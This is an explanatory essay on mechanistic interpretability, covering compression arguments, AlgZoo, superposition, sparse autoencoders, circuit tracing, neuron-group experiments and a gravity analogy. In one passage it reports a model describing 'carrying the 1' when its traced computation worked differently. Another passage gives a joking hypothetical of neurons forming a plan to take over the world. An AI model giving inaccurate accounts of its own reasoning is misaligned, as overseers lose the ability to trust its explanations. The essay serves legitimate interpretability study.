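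The conjecture is also unproven. A slightly stronger version, in which V must reject every circuit without the property instead of 99% of random ones, would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. NP = coNP would mean, roughly, that every logic puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none. ARC's version avoids this equivalence because V may accept some circuits that lack the property.

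### The case that networks don't compress

Lillicrap and Kording, by contrast, doubt that a network trained on a real task has a description short enough for a person to hold in mind.

A simple count supports them. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different files of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 990 bits, and each description fits at most one file. So fewer than one file in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, whatever the method. Nearly every possible list of weights therefore has no description much shorter than itself.

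Training doesn't choose weights at random, so the count doesn't show whether trained networks are among the exceptions. The stronger reason to doubt that they all have short explanations is that many tasks need a lot of information. A network that can tell a hundred dog breeds apart has to store something about each one. If a network has memorised the results of a thousand coin tosses, no explanation that gives all its answers can be much shorter than the list of results.

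The network that adds modulo 113 was rather like this early in its training. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, about 3,800. In the first 1,400 passes through these examples, it memorised the answers and did badly on all other pairs. The wave method grew gradually while the memorised answers were still in place. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the network lost the memorised answers and began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. A penalty on large weights, called weight decay, drove the change, because the wave method needs less weight than the memorised answers.

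Researchers call this late jump in performance *grokking*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the network typically becomes less complex when the jump happens, as measured, for example, by the length of its shortest description. So whether a short explanation exists can depend on when the engineers stop training. Nanda's networks never made the jump without weight decay or similar regularization.

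One reply optimists can make to the case against compression is that an explanation doesn't have to include everything a network has stored. A person can understand a telephone directory without knowing any of the numbers, because the rule for looking up a name is short. Similarly, there may be a short account of how a language model retrieves the facts it has stored. This reply is good where the method is separate from the stored information. It is weaker for recognising dogs, because what the network has stored about ears and fur may be the method.

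The other reply is that a network can look incompressible to people using the wrong tools. When researchers looked for waves in networks that had learned to multiply and give the remainder, they found a dense mixture of all the frequencies. They concluded that these networks used a less interpretable method than networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the analysis produced the mixture.

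Each number can be replaced with an exponent. With 5 as the divisor, 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ leave the remainders 1, 2, 4 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4, add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. The remainders repeat every four steps, so an exponent of 5 gives the same remainder as an exponent of 1, which is 2. Multiplying directly gives 12, which also leaves a remainder of 2. Using exponents turns multiplication into addition, which the waves can describe. When the researchers arranged the numbers by their exponents, they needed only a few frequencies to describe what had seemed to require all of them.

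Neither reply proves that every network has a short explanation. The multiplication result shows that people can be wrong when they say a network has none, but correcting them took a specific piece of nineteenth-century mathematics. Nobody knows what mathematics would give a short explanation of a network that recognises dogs, or whether such mathematics exists.

### A network with 432 weights

ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, as a challenge to people who hope to understand networks completely. The best-studied ones take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

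The smallest of these that ARC describes has ten weights and takes two numbers as input, so the second largest is the smaller one. Its error rate is about 1 in 13,000. ARC showed that for some inputs the network compares one number multiplied by a₀ with the other multiplied by a₁. The two multipliers should be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,000. The network therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost equal, and the error rate can be calculated with a little geometry, without any testing. Understanding this also let ARC choose ten better weights by hand. The new network makes no mistakes, and its two hidden units compute max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x), as in the difference network for "exclusive or".

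ARC has an unusually strict standard for full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting. It measures, in bits, the coincidences that someone has to accept, where one bit is as surprising as a correct guess about a coin toss. For the ten-weight network, the signs and rough sizes of the weights contribute 14 bits, four further comparisons add 4, and the near matches between multipliers in two places add 22, for a total of 40. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and the ten-weight network plausibly meets that standard.

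| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Has ARC explained it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Almost 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

In the largest of the three, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. For example, one tracks the difference between the largest number so far and the latest one, so it drops to around zero when a new largest number arrives. From this, ARC built a network by hand that does the task with 99% accuracy, but it has 22 hidden units, and its parts don't all correspond to parts of the trained network. Most of the other 11 units in the trained network depend on one another in complicated ways. Approximations that work well for one unit also become less accurate as the units get more complicated. People who took up the challenge have described more of the trained network's structure, but said their accounts were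 still incomplete.

Researchers applied different tests to the 432-weight network and the 200,000-weight network that adds, so these results don't show that the smaller one is harder to understand. Nanda and colleagues asked whether a formula reproduces what the larger network does. ARC asks for an estimate of the smaller network's accuracy, deduced from its weights, that is as good as an estimate from random tests using the same amount of compute. ARC says it would consider achieving this a major breakthrough. By the ordinary standard of explaining what the parts do, people already understand some of the 432-weight network.

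AlgZoo still counts against the last step of the argument, that ordinary effort is enough to understand a network. The network is small enough to print on one sheet of paper, the task takes one sentence to state, and specialists have put substantial effort into explaining it. A large language model can easily do the same task, so, as ARC points out, anyone who claims to understand such a model completely should be able to explain this small network.

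### More than one explanation

A network that has a short explanation may have several. For example, the counting network's output is h1 − 2·h2, which we have explained so far by saying that h1 counts the inputs and h2 corrects the double count. But the output can also be written as (h1 − h2) − h2, where h1 − h2 is 1 when at least one input is on and h2 is 1 when both are. So another researcher could say that the network works out "at least one" and "both", and subtracts the second from the first.

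Experiments on the network's parts don't settle which researcher is right, because each can correctly predict the result of their own experiment. Suppose that both inputs are on and each researcher cancels the step for "both". The first sets h2 to 0, leaves h1, the count, at 2, and correctly predicts an output of 2. The second sets h2 to 0 but also lowers h1 to 1, so that "at least one" stays at 1, and correctly predicts an output of 1. Hu and colleagues note that in large networks, other parts sometimes compensate for the change, which makes the result even harder to interpret.

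The problem is worse if researchers can match a network to a method however they like, for example by using any lookup table to translate the network's activity into the method's steps. If each input produces a different pattern of activity, a table can turn each pattern into whatever number the method needs at each step. By this standard, a network that adds using waves could also appear to add by counting up by ones, so the match would give no information about how the network works.

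One reply is to count the table as part of the explanation. For the network that adds modulo 113, a table would need up to 12,769 entries, one for each pair of inputs, whereas the wave formula needs only five frequencies and a few lines of trigonometry. A match that needs a long table is not a short explanation, even if the matched method is simple. This reply doesn't settle every case, because the two accounts of the counting network are equally short.

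Another reply is that rival accounts may be the same in the ways that matter. Hu and colleagues cite work in which researchers repeatedly trained the tool that splits a network's activity into features. The individual features changed between runs, but together they covered the same part of the activity each time.

Two accounts that agree on the old inputs can also differ on new ones. If the first input is 0.3 and the second is 0, the counting network outputs 0.3. The counting account gives the same result, since the total is 0.3 and there is nothing to correct. The "at least one" account doesn't give an output here, because it is neither true nor false that an input of 0.3 is on. Both accounts are correct for inputs of 0 and 1, so someone who cares only about those inputs can use either.

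## How much of a large language model has been explained

The last step of the argument is that people already understand the networks they build, or will with ordinary effort. Experts give very different figures for how much anyone understands the large language models behind chatbots. The Algorithmic Bridge's *No One Knows How AI Works* quotes Amodei's guess of maybe 3%. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that about 90% of the parts he had checked in one large model have a single main job. Both could be right, because Amodei was guessing how much people know about how networks work, while Cammarata was counting parts with a clear role, and someone can name most of a machine's parts without knowing how it works.

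*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, warns that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

### Features, circuits and superposition

The most direct way to understand a large network would be to say what each unit does and how the units fit together, as with the counting network. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others proposed doing this for image networks. They looked for features, such as curves, wheels and windows, and for the circuits that connect them. For instance, a unit that detects cars might get its input from earlier units that detect windows and wheels, with positive weights for windows near the top and wheels near the bottom. From those weights, one can predict that the unit will respond more weakly to an upside-down car.

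Many neurons didn't fit this plan. The best-known example, in Google's 2014 image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic* because they have several meanings. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two more examples from an image classifier called ResNet50. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall birds that walk on the ground, and combination locks.

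The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates the idea with pairs of neurons. For example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together could mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so the network gains nothing, but 512 neurons form 130,816 pairs.

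But if a text mentions a cat and a chair, all three neurons fire, and their activity doesn't show whether the text also mentions bread. The scheme therefore works only if features that share neurons rarely occur together. It also makes single neurons misleading. Neuron 1 responds to both cats and chairs only because the network ran short of neurons. Researchers came to think the same of the cat-and-car neuron, and that it could serve for two unrelated things because cats and cars seldom appear in the same picture.

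If superposition is common, naming individual neurons is mostly a waste of effort, and researchers need to find meaningful combinations of neurons instead. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to find them. It approximates the model's activity x as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons and each f is the strength of that pattern on the current text. Training keeps the sum close to x, while a penalty on the strengths keeps nearly all of them at zero. Each pattern is called a feature, and a person or another model can name it by reading the texts on which its strength is high. On a small one-layer language model, the method produced many features that people could interpret.

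In 2024 Anthropic used the same approach to identify millions of features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When the researchers strengthened one connected with the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant. So the feature affected the output and wasn't just active when the topic came up. But according to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged at the time that a map of what a model represents doesn't explain all of its calculations.

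The maps then turned out to be less reliable than they had looked. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. The maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as detecting lies.

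### Tracing a single answer

A list of features is like the names h1 and h2 without the weights between them. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on *circuit tracing*, a method for finding the connections that matter for one particular answer. It works roughly like this:

1. The researchers train a replacement for the model's neurons. It consists of features that are rarely active and that together reproduce the neurons' effect as closely as possible.
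2. They run one prompt and record which features are active.
3. They calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers each later one, and draw a graph that leads from the words of the prompt to the answer.
4. They remove weak connections, and group and name the features that remain.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen some of these features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

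One of their examples was the sum 36 + 59. The graph showed two parallel routes. Features on one route represented the approximate size of the total, around 92. Features on the other represented the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

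The two-route account is an explanation and not just a derivation, because it predicts what would change the result. Blocking the route for last digits should leave the answer about the right size but make its last digit unreliable. The account also shows why asking a chatbot how it works is a poor substitute for examining it. The chatbot learned from text containing many descriptions of carrying the 1, so it can repeat them whether or not it adds that way.

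TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes another result. Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". They found that features for words that rhyme with "grab it", including "rabbit", were already active at the break between the lines, though they had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The code showed that the model produces one token at a time, but not that the end of a line could influence its beginning.

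Each graph covers only one prompt, though, so a different sum or couplet needs a new graph. The replacement reproduces the neurons' effect imperfectly, and the graph puts the difference into an error term that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the amount of attention each word received as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. That is a sizeable omission, since attention distinguished the Clock from the Pizza in the small networks that add.

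### Another look at the cat-and-car neuron

Circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders both replace the network's neurons with something easier to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers can mostly skip this step because the neurons were already readable. His position is surprising because, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* notes, he co-wrote the 2020 research and later launched the OpenAI project that could label only about 2% of a language model's neurons.

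Cammarata had seen the pictures of cats and cars hundreds of times before he went back to them and asked what single thing they might have in common. He saw a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes suppress it, and it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

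These extra cases matter more than the label because someone who thinks the neuron means "V shape" has a reason to expect it to respond to a pool table, while someone who thinks it means "cats and cars" doesn't. They don't prove that the neuron is only a V detector, though. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes an earlier description of the neuron that also lists the legs of cats, which fit less obviously. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars. The revised claim is that the shape explains why these things share a neuron, which is more modest and probably easier to defend.

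Cammarata calls this general process *recursive generalisation*. A neuron starts by responding to one pattern and, as training continues, comes to respond to others, each related to one it already responds to. One neuron in a language model responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Anyone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the mixture arbitrary. Another neuron mostly responded to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found words beginning with "pr".

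There are two rival explanations of why a neuron has several meanings. One is superposition, in which unrelated meanings share a neuron because they rarely occur together, and the other is recursive generalisation, in which they share it because the network treats them as similar. Cammarata helped propose both and now thinks the second is basically right. If it is, researchers don't have to separate these meanings before they study a network, though they may have to stop expecting its concepts to match ordinary nouns. Cammarata now thinks of a neuron as a kind of gate, and asks what it lets through and what it keeps out.

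A clever person can find something in common between almost any two things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* unintentionally illustrates the danger with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things. Its explanation is that they are all made in Italy. The list alone can't show whether this is a discovery or a lucky guess, so the explanation needs to be tested on new examples, such as an Italian accordion and the same model made in Germany. ResNet50's neurons would be harder to explain, such as one that responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds. Clock faces and combination locks both have round dials with marks on them, but it is difficult to see what they share with tall birds.

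Whether a neuron has one meaning also depends on which concepts people start with. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) shows this with two small networks built by hand to classify points on a plane. It calls one network monosemantic, meaning that each neuron has a single meaning, and the other polysemantic, but notes that the labels would swap if the axes were turned by 45 degrees. For example, a neuron that responds when x + y is positive seems to mix two things to someone who thinks in terms of left, right, up and down, but the same neuron responds to one thing for someone who thinks in diagonals.

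This supports Cammarata's remark that polysemanticity is often a claim about the observer. If so, calling a neuron "monosemantic" is also partly a claim about the observer. But the observer's choice of concepts can't change whether the description predicts what the neuron will do next.

### What the percentages count

Much of the excitement about the essay came from two numbers. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted about 5,200 (1.7%) of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

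The difference is too large to be chance, since a random sample of 500 will usually be within about four percentage points of the true figure. The network's weights haven't changed since 2023, so the remaining explanations are better tools and a different standard. The published figures don't show how much of the difference is due to each.

The 2023 standard tested whether an explanation of a neuron could predict its activity. A language model read some text on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. A second run of the model, given only this explanation, predicted how active the neuron would be on each word of a text. The researchers scored the explanation by how closely the predictions tracked the real activity. Only 1.7% of neurons passed by the project's most generous measure.

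A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to words containing "pr", and weakly and irregularly to a hundred other things. A reasonable judge would say it has one main meaning, but predictions based on the description "pr" would miss all the weak responses. Whether these matter depends on how they combine. In the small networks that pick the largest of four numbers, the small unexplained parts turned out to be harmless, but nobody found a short proof that they had to be.

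The 90% figure comes from a different model and uses a different unit, the *neuron pole*. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction is one pole. Cammarata audited the neuron poles of Qwen3-32B, a large model with public weights. He estimates that roughly 90% have one main function, often with minor related ones, that about 7% have two related functions, and that nobody yet understands the remaining 2 to 4%. A neuron that responded to legal terms at its positive pole and to fish at its negative pole would count as two poles in the 90%, though most people would call the neuron polysemantic.

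| Network | What counts as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | A written explanation predicts the neuron's activity closely enough | 1.7% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of a sample of neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | The pole has one main job, perhaps with related offshoots | About 90% of poles |

An older count shows how much the result depends on the standard used. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an experiment that required only that a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what activates a neuron. By this standard, 35% of neurons were interpretable in ordinary models and 60% in models with a different activation function. The models were not GPT-2 XL, so these figures can't be compared with the others either. Nobody took the 35% figure to mean that a third of the problem was solved.

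Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and ran the study of modular addition, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and he told followers that the work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Zvi Mowshowitz, in a review on his newsletter thezvi, calls the essay a solid contribution that is overstated in places, and says that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

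Cammarata, more cautious than some of his admirers, calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary, and the shares depend on where he set certain thresholds. He also reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3. The evidence is due in a technical companion paper, which had not appeared when IBTimes UK covered the essay. Scoring the new descriptions of the 500 GPT-2 XL neurons with the 2023 test would resolve much of the uncertainty about where the improvement came from. If half the descriptions passed, most of the improvement would be due to the tools.

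### What a name leaves out

Even if the companion paper appeared and every neuron in a large model had an accurate name, the names alone wouldn't determine what the model does. In the counting network, for example, changing the output from h1 − 2·h2 to h1 − h2 turns a test for "exactly one" into a test for "at least one", even though h1 still counts the inputs that are on and h2 still detects when both are on.

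Nanda argues that a neuron in a large model may play a role in combination with others that isn't apparent when it is studied alone. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Even counting only pairs, the simplest combinations, GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion. Nobody could inspect them all, so researchers need a way to find the groups that matter for a particular behaviour.

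Goodfire's essay describes an attempt to explain one answer from Qwen3-32B. The model correctly answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* that takes two steps, from the film to its hero Simba and from Simba to Scar. The researchers traced the answer and found a group of 18 neurons connected with the film. When they removed these neurons, the model answered "Simba", as if it had stopped after the first step. The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, whereas removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

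This experiment has a sensible control and shows that the group matters. As Yavuz (2026) points out in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, it leaves open whether all 18 neurons were necessary, whether a different group would have done as well, and whether the neurons carry anything specific to the question. The public write-up doesn't describe how Goodfire chose the size of the group or removed the neurons. Yavuz didn't test those 18 neurons, but he ran similar experiments on smaller models with groups of 12. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, so he could test every one.

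His first experiment shows why controls matter. A small model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, and he picked 12 neurons that strongly affected the choice. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons had similar effects on rephrased and new questions. By the usual standards, they seemed to be responsible for the model's knowledge of capitals.

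Then he replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions, and almost nothing changed, because their values were nearly the same whatever the country. The answer depended on these neurons, but they showed no sign of storing anything about Paris. A researcher who had stopped at the comparison with random neurons could easily have mislabeled them.

The second experiment tested three small models on two-step questions like the Lion King riddle. Yavuz took the activity of 12 neurons when the model answered only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied it into the run on the full question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying 12 random neurons never did. The 12 chosen neurons evidently carried some information about the question. But copying in their activity from an unrelated question also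 produced much of the effect, so part of it was just disruption.

The full group was rarely necessary. On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, Yavuz found two subsets that shared no neurons and could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model was less sure of its original answer, though he chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. So the claim "these neurons make the model say Scar" can be equally true of two separate groups, much as the counting network has two equally good explanations.

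The group also had much less effect on other two-step questions. An account of how a model gets from *The Lion King* to Scar may therefore explain little about how it gets from the Eiffel Tower to Paris, even though a person would describe both as the same kind of reasoning.

A more systematic search gives some idea of how often small groups are enough. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding groups of neurons without specifying the behaviour in advance. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, the method found thousands of these groups, involved in behaviours such as grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of being both necessary and sufficient, within at least one layer, on 10.3% of new prompts.

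The 10.3% figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because he counted parts and this study counted prompts. The result is encouraging for an automatic search of a whole model, and some of the remaining prompts may pass with a better method. But a prompt can pass because of what happens in a single layer, so 10.3% is not the share of answers anyone can explain from beginning to end.

The concepts people most want to find may also not correspond to any single part of a model. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compared human concepts with basic units extracted from Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. A concept rarely matched a single unit, and recovering it more often took several together. Cammarata similarly expects "deception" to break up into smaller pieces that nobody would guess without looking.

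### How far researchers expect to get

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, said in October 2024 that for fundamental reasons he didn't believe people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, though they might get some interesting clues. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* reports that he instead put his hope in building systems that reach their answers through steps people can interpret. He has still contributed to the field, as a senior adviser on Barez and colleagues' survey. Olah, who was central to starting the search for circuits, has acknowledged that a large fraction of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

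Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised the whole programme in 2025. They doubted that anyone could compress a model that fills a large disk into an account short enough for a person to grasp, and they thought researchers should start from large-scale patterns in a model's activity instead of its smallest parts. Their point about compression is close to Lillicrap and Kording's and has the same strengths and weaknesses.

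In 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after reporting negative results from using them on practical tasks. Late that year, it turned to partial aims that it could test on such tasks. Barez and colleagues call this approach pragmatic interpretability and contrast it with ambitious interpretability, which seeks a complete account of the mechanism. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious approach at about the same time. That approach is attractive mainly because an account of the mechanism might reveal failures that practical tests miss because no one thought to test for them.

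Nanda and Gao disagree about strategy, but Nanda strongly seconded Gao when he wrote that "we don't understand how neural networks work". Neither would accept the last step of the argument, and the specialised research programme they are arguing over is hard to describe as ordinary effort.

Cammarata's essay compares a network to a jigsaw or a crossword, where each solved piece narrows down the possibilities for the ones around it. If that is right, mapping the whole network may be easier than going straight for a practical target, such as finding the concept of deception among thousands of unidentified neurons. Nanda doubts whether the map would ever be complete enough to guarantee that nothing important was missing. Cammarata also raises the idea that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what people need, but he labels it highly speculative.

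## The comparison with gravity

Few specialists would accept the last step of the argument, that people already understand the networks they build. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (If Anyone Builds It), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all acknowledged that the field lacks this understanding. A defender of the argument can concede this and reply that nobody fully understands gravity either, yet gravity is science, not magic, and people rely on it every day.

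Gravity can support two opposite conclusions. One is that incomplete understanding is normal in science and does no harm. The other is that people can know a law without being able to predict what will happen. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, but astronomers can't use it to work out where Earth will be in its orbit 200 million years from now.

The part about magic is true but doesn't settle much. In a discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one commenter wrote that a trained model's results can be surprising "but there's no fairy dust here". Another, ACCount37, agreed but replied that this doesn't mean anyone understands how the model works, since there is no fairy dust in the human brain either. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) calls chatbots magical only in the sense that they grant a wish without any explanation of how. A network can do this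 even though every step of its computation is ordinary arithmetic.

### A law without a cause

Isaac Newton published his law of gravity in 1687. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, attract each other with a force of G·m₁·m₂/r², where G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The law gives the strength of the pull but doesn't explain why the Sun can pull on a planet across empty space. In the *General Scholium*, an appendix he added to his book in 1713, Newton admitted that he had not found the cause and wrote "I frame no hypotheses". He thought it was enough that gravity exists, follows the law, and accounts for the motions of the planets, comets and sea.

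Newton was arguing against a theory that did offer a cause. Followers of René Descartes held that a vortex, an enormous whirlpool of fine matter, carries the planets around the Sun. Newton objected that this doesn't match how the planets move. A planet speeds up as it nears the Sun, so that the line between them sweeps out equal areas in equal times. For a vortex to produce this, he argued, matter four times as far from the Sun would have to take 16 times as long to go round, but a planet four times as far away takes only eight times as long. Comets also cross the planets' paths in all directions, which they could hardly do if a whirlpool filled the space between the planets.

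The law described the motions correctly without a mechanism, while the theory that had one got them wrong. This is good evidence that science can manage with incomplete understanding, and the law's later history strengthens it.

In the 1840s the planet Uranus was drifting away from its calculated path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the law of gravity was right and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and he calculated where that planet must be. In 1846 Johann Galle, in Berlin, found Neptune on the first night of his search, within one degree of Le Verrier's predicted position.

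The law was also precise enough for astronomers to find where it failed. Under the law, a planet pulled only by the Sun goes round the same ellipse for ever, but the ellipse would gradually turn if the pull weakened with distance slightly faster or slower than the law requires. The planets' farthest points from the Sun seem to stay put, which Newton cited as evidence that the law is accurate. Mercury's ellipse does turn, however. The pull of the other planets explains most of the turning but leaves 43 arcseconds a century unexplained, which is less than one degree in 8,000 years. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but this time nobody found one. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity, which describes gravity as a curvature of space and time, accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds.

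Physicists still have no tested quantum theory of gravity, one that reconciles Einstein's theory with the physics of atoms and particles. But this gap matters mainly for the centres of black holes and the first moments of the universe, so it is no reason to doubt eclipse forecasts.

### Which half is missing

The comparison fails because people know the large-scale law of gravity but not its deeper mechanism, and their knowledge of neural networks is nearly the reverse. They know a network's low-level mechanism, down to the last multiplication, but not the law of its large-scale behaviour. ACCount37's own comparison fits better: applying today's mathematics to the largest models is a bit like trying to understand a web browser from knowing how a transistor works.

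This difference makes the comparison with gravity much less reassuring. An engineer planning a satellite's orbit doesn't need to know why masses attract each other, because Newton's law applies to new orbits as well as old ones, and general relativity gives the size of its error. Knowing that a chatbot multiplies and adds isn't enough to predict how it will answer a new request. Amodei writes that people don't use AI in many applications, such as high-stakes financial or safety-critical ones, because nobody can fully set the limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. He calls the opacity a legal barrier to using AI for mortgage decisions, which the law requires lenders to explain.

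Neural networks have been tested too, and AlphaFold's record, for example, is a good reason to believe its next prediction about a protein. But without a law that connects tested cases to untested ones, a good record mostly supports trust in cases like those already tested. The two small networks for "exclusive or" matched on all four inputs in the table but gave different outputs for (½, ½). Newton's law does connect tested cases to untested ones, since the same formula covers a falling apple and a planet that nobody had yet seen.

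Researchers do know some large-scale regularities. As engineers make a language model bigger and train it on more text, its loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, and they can extend the curve to estimate the loss of a model they haven't built. That estimate is an average over a huge amount of text, and it doesn't show which answers will be wrong or what new abilities will come with the lower loss. MIT Technology Review (2024) reports that most of the field's surprises concern how models learn to do things nobody has shown them how to do.

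The same article quotes a comparison that people in the field often make, with physics at the beginning of the 20th century, when experiments kept producing results that nobody could fully explain. This is fairer to networks than a comparison with gravity. It is encouraging because physicists went on to explain many of those results, but less encouraging about harm, because physicists of that period handled radium without knowing what it was doing to their bodies.

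### Three bodies and an exact solution

The comparison with gravity better supports people who stress how little a law can reveal about behaviour. Their usual example is the three-body problem. Newton could derive the paths of two bodies that attract each other, such as the Sun and one planet, but adding a third body makes the problem much harder, even though the law stays the same.

*An Old Galactic Result* (Lipton, 2014) distinguishes simulating three bodies from solving the three-body problem. Simulating them is straightforward. A computer calculates the gravitational pulls at one moment, moves each body a little, and repeats. Solving the problem in Newton's sense means finding a formula that directly gives the bodies' positions at any chosen time.

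A body's position takes three numbers to describe and its velocity takes another three, so two bodies have 12 unknowns and three bodies have 18. Ten quantities, including the total energy, never change, and mathematicians can use each one to eliminate an unknown. Henkel (2001), in *Sur la solution de Sundman du problème des trois corps*, explains that they can eliminate two more unknowns by other means. This removes all 12 unknowns for two bodies but leaves six for three. In 1887 Heinrich Bruns proved that no other constant quantities of the same algebraic kind exist.

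Popular accounts often conclude that the three-body problem has no solution. But in 1909 the Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman published an exact one, in the form of an infinite sum. His method had three main steps:

1. He replaced ordinary time with a new variable, like a clock whose ticks cover less and less real time as two bodies approach each other. With this clock, the calculation can continue through a collision between two bodies, where their speeds would otherwise become infinite.
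2. He proved that all three bodies can't collide at once unless the system's angular momentum, a measure of its overall rotation, is zero. He left that case out.
3. He squeezed the whole of the past and future into the numbers between −1 and 1. If τ is the number for a given moment, each coordinate of each body is a sum of the form a₀ + a₁τ + a₂τ² + …, and this sum approaches the right answer at every moment.

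The third step also makes the solution useless for calculation, because the powers of τ shrink very slowly when τ is close to 1. When τ is 0.5, τ²⁰ is already about one millionth, but when τ is 0.999999, the exponent has to reach nearly 14 million before the power is that small.

*Exposition of Sundman's Regularization of the Three-Body Problem* (Yeomans, 1966) describes the astronomer Belorizky's estimate of how many terms the sum needs. Belorizky chose a very easy case, in which the bodies stay at the corners of an equilateral triangle and travel in circles. He wanted their positions to one decimal place after about a sixth of a revolution.

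| Share of the total mass in each of the two lighter bodies | Terms needed |
|---|---|
| 1/3 (all three are equal) | More than 10^80,000 |
| 1/10 | More than 10^170,000 |
| 1/200 | More than 10^8,000,000 |

In the last case, τ is a decimal that starts with more than ten million nines. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so no computer could ever add up that many terms. But a pocket calculator can produce the same answer, because the bodies move in circles and the two coordinates are the cosine and sine of the angle, 0.5 and 0.8.

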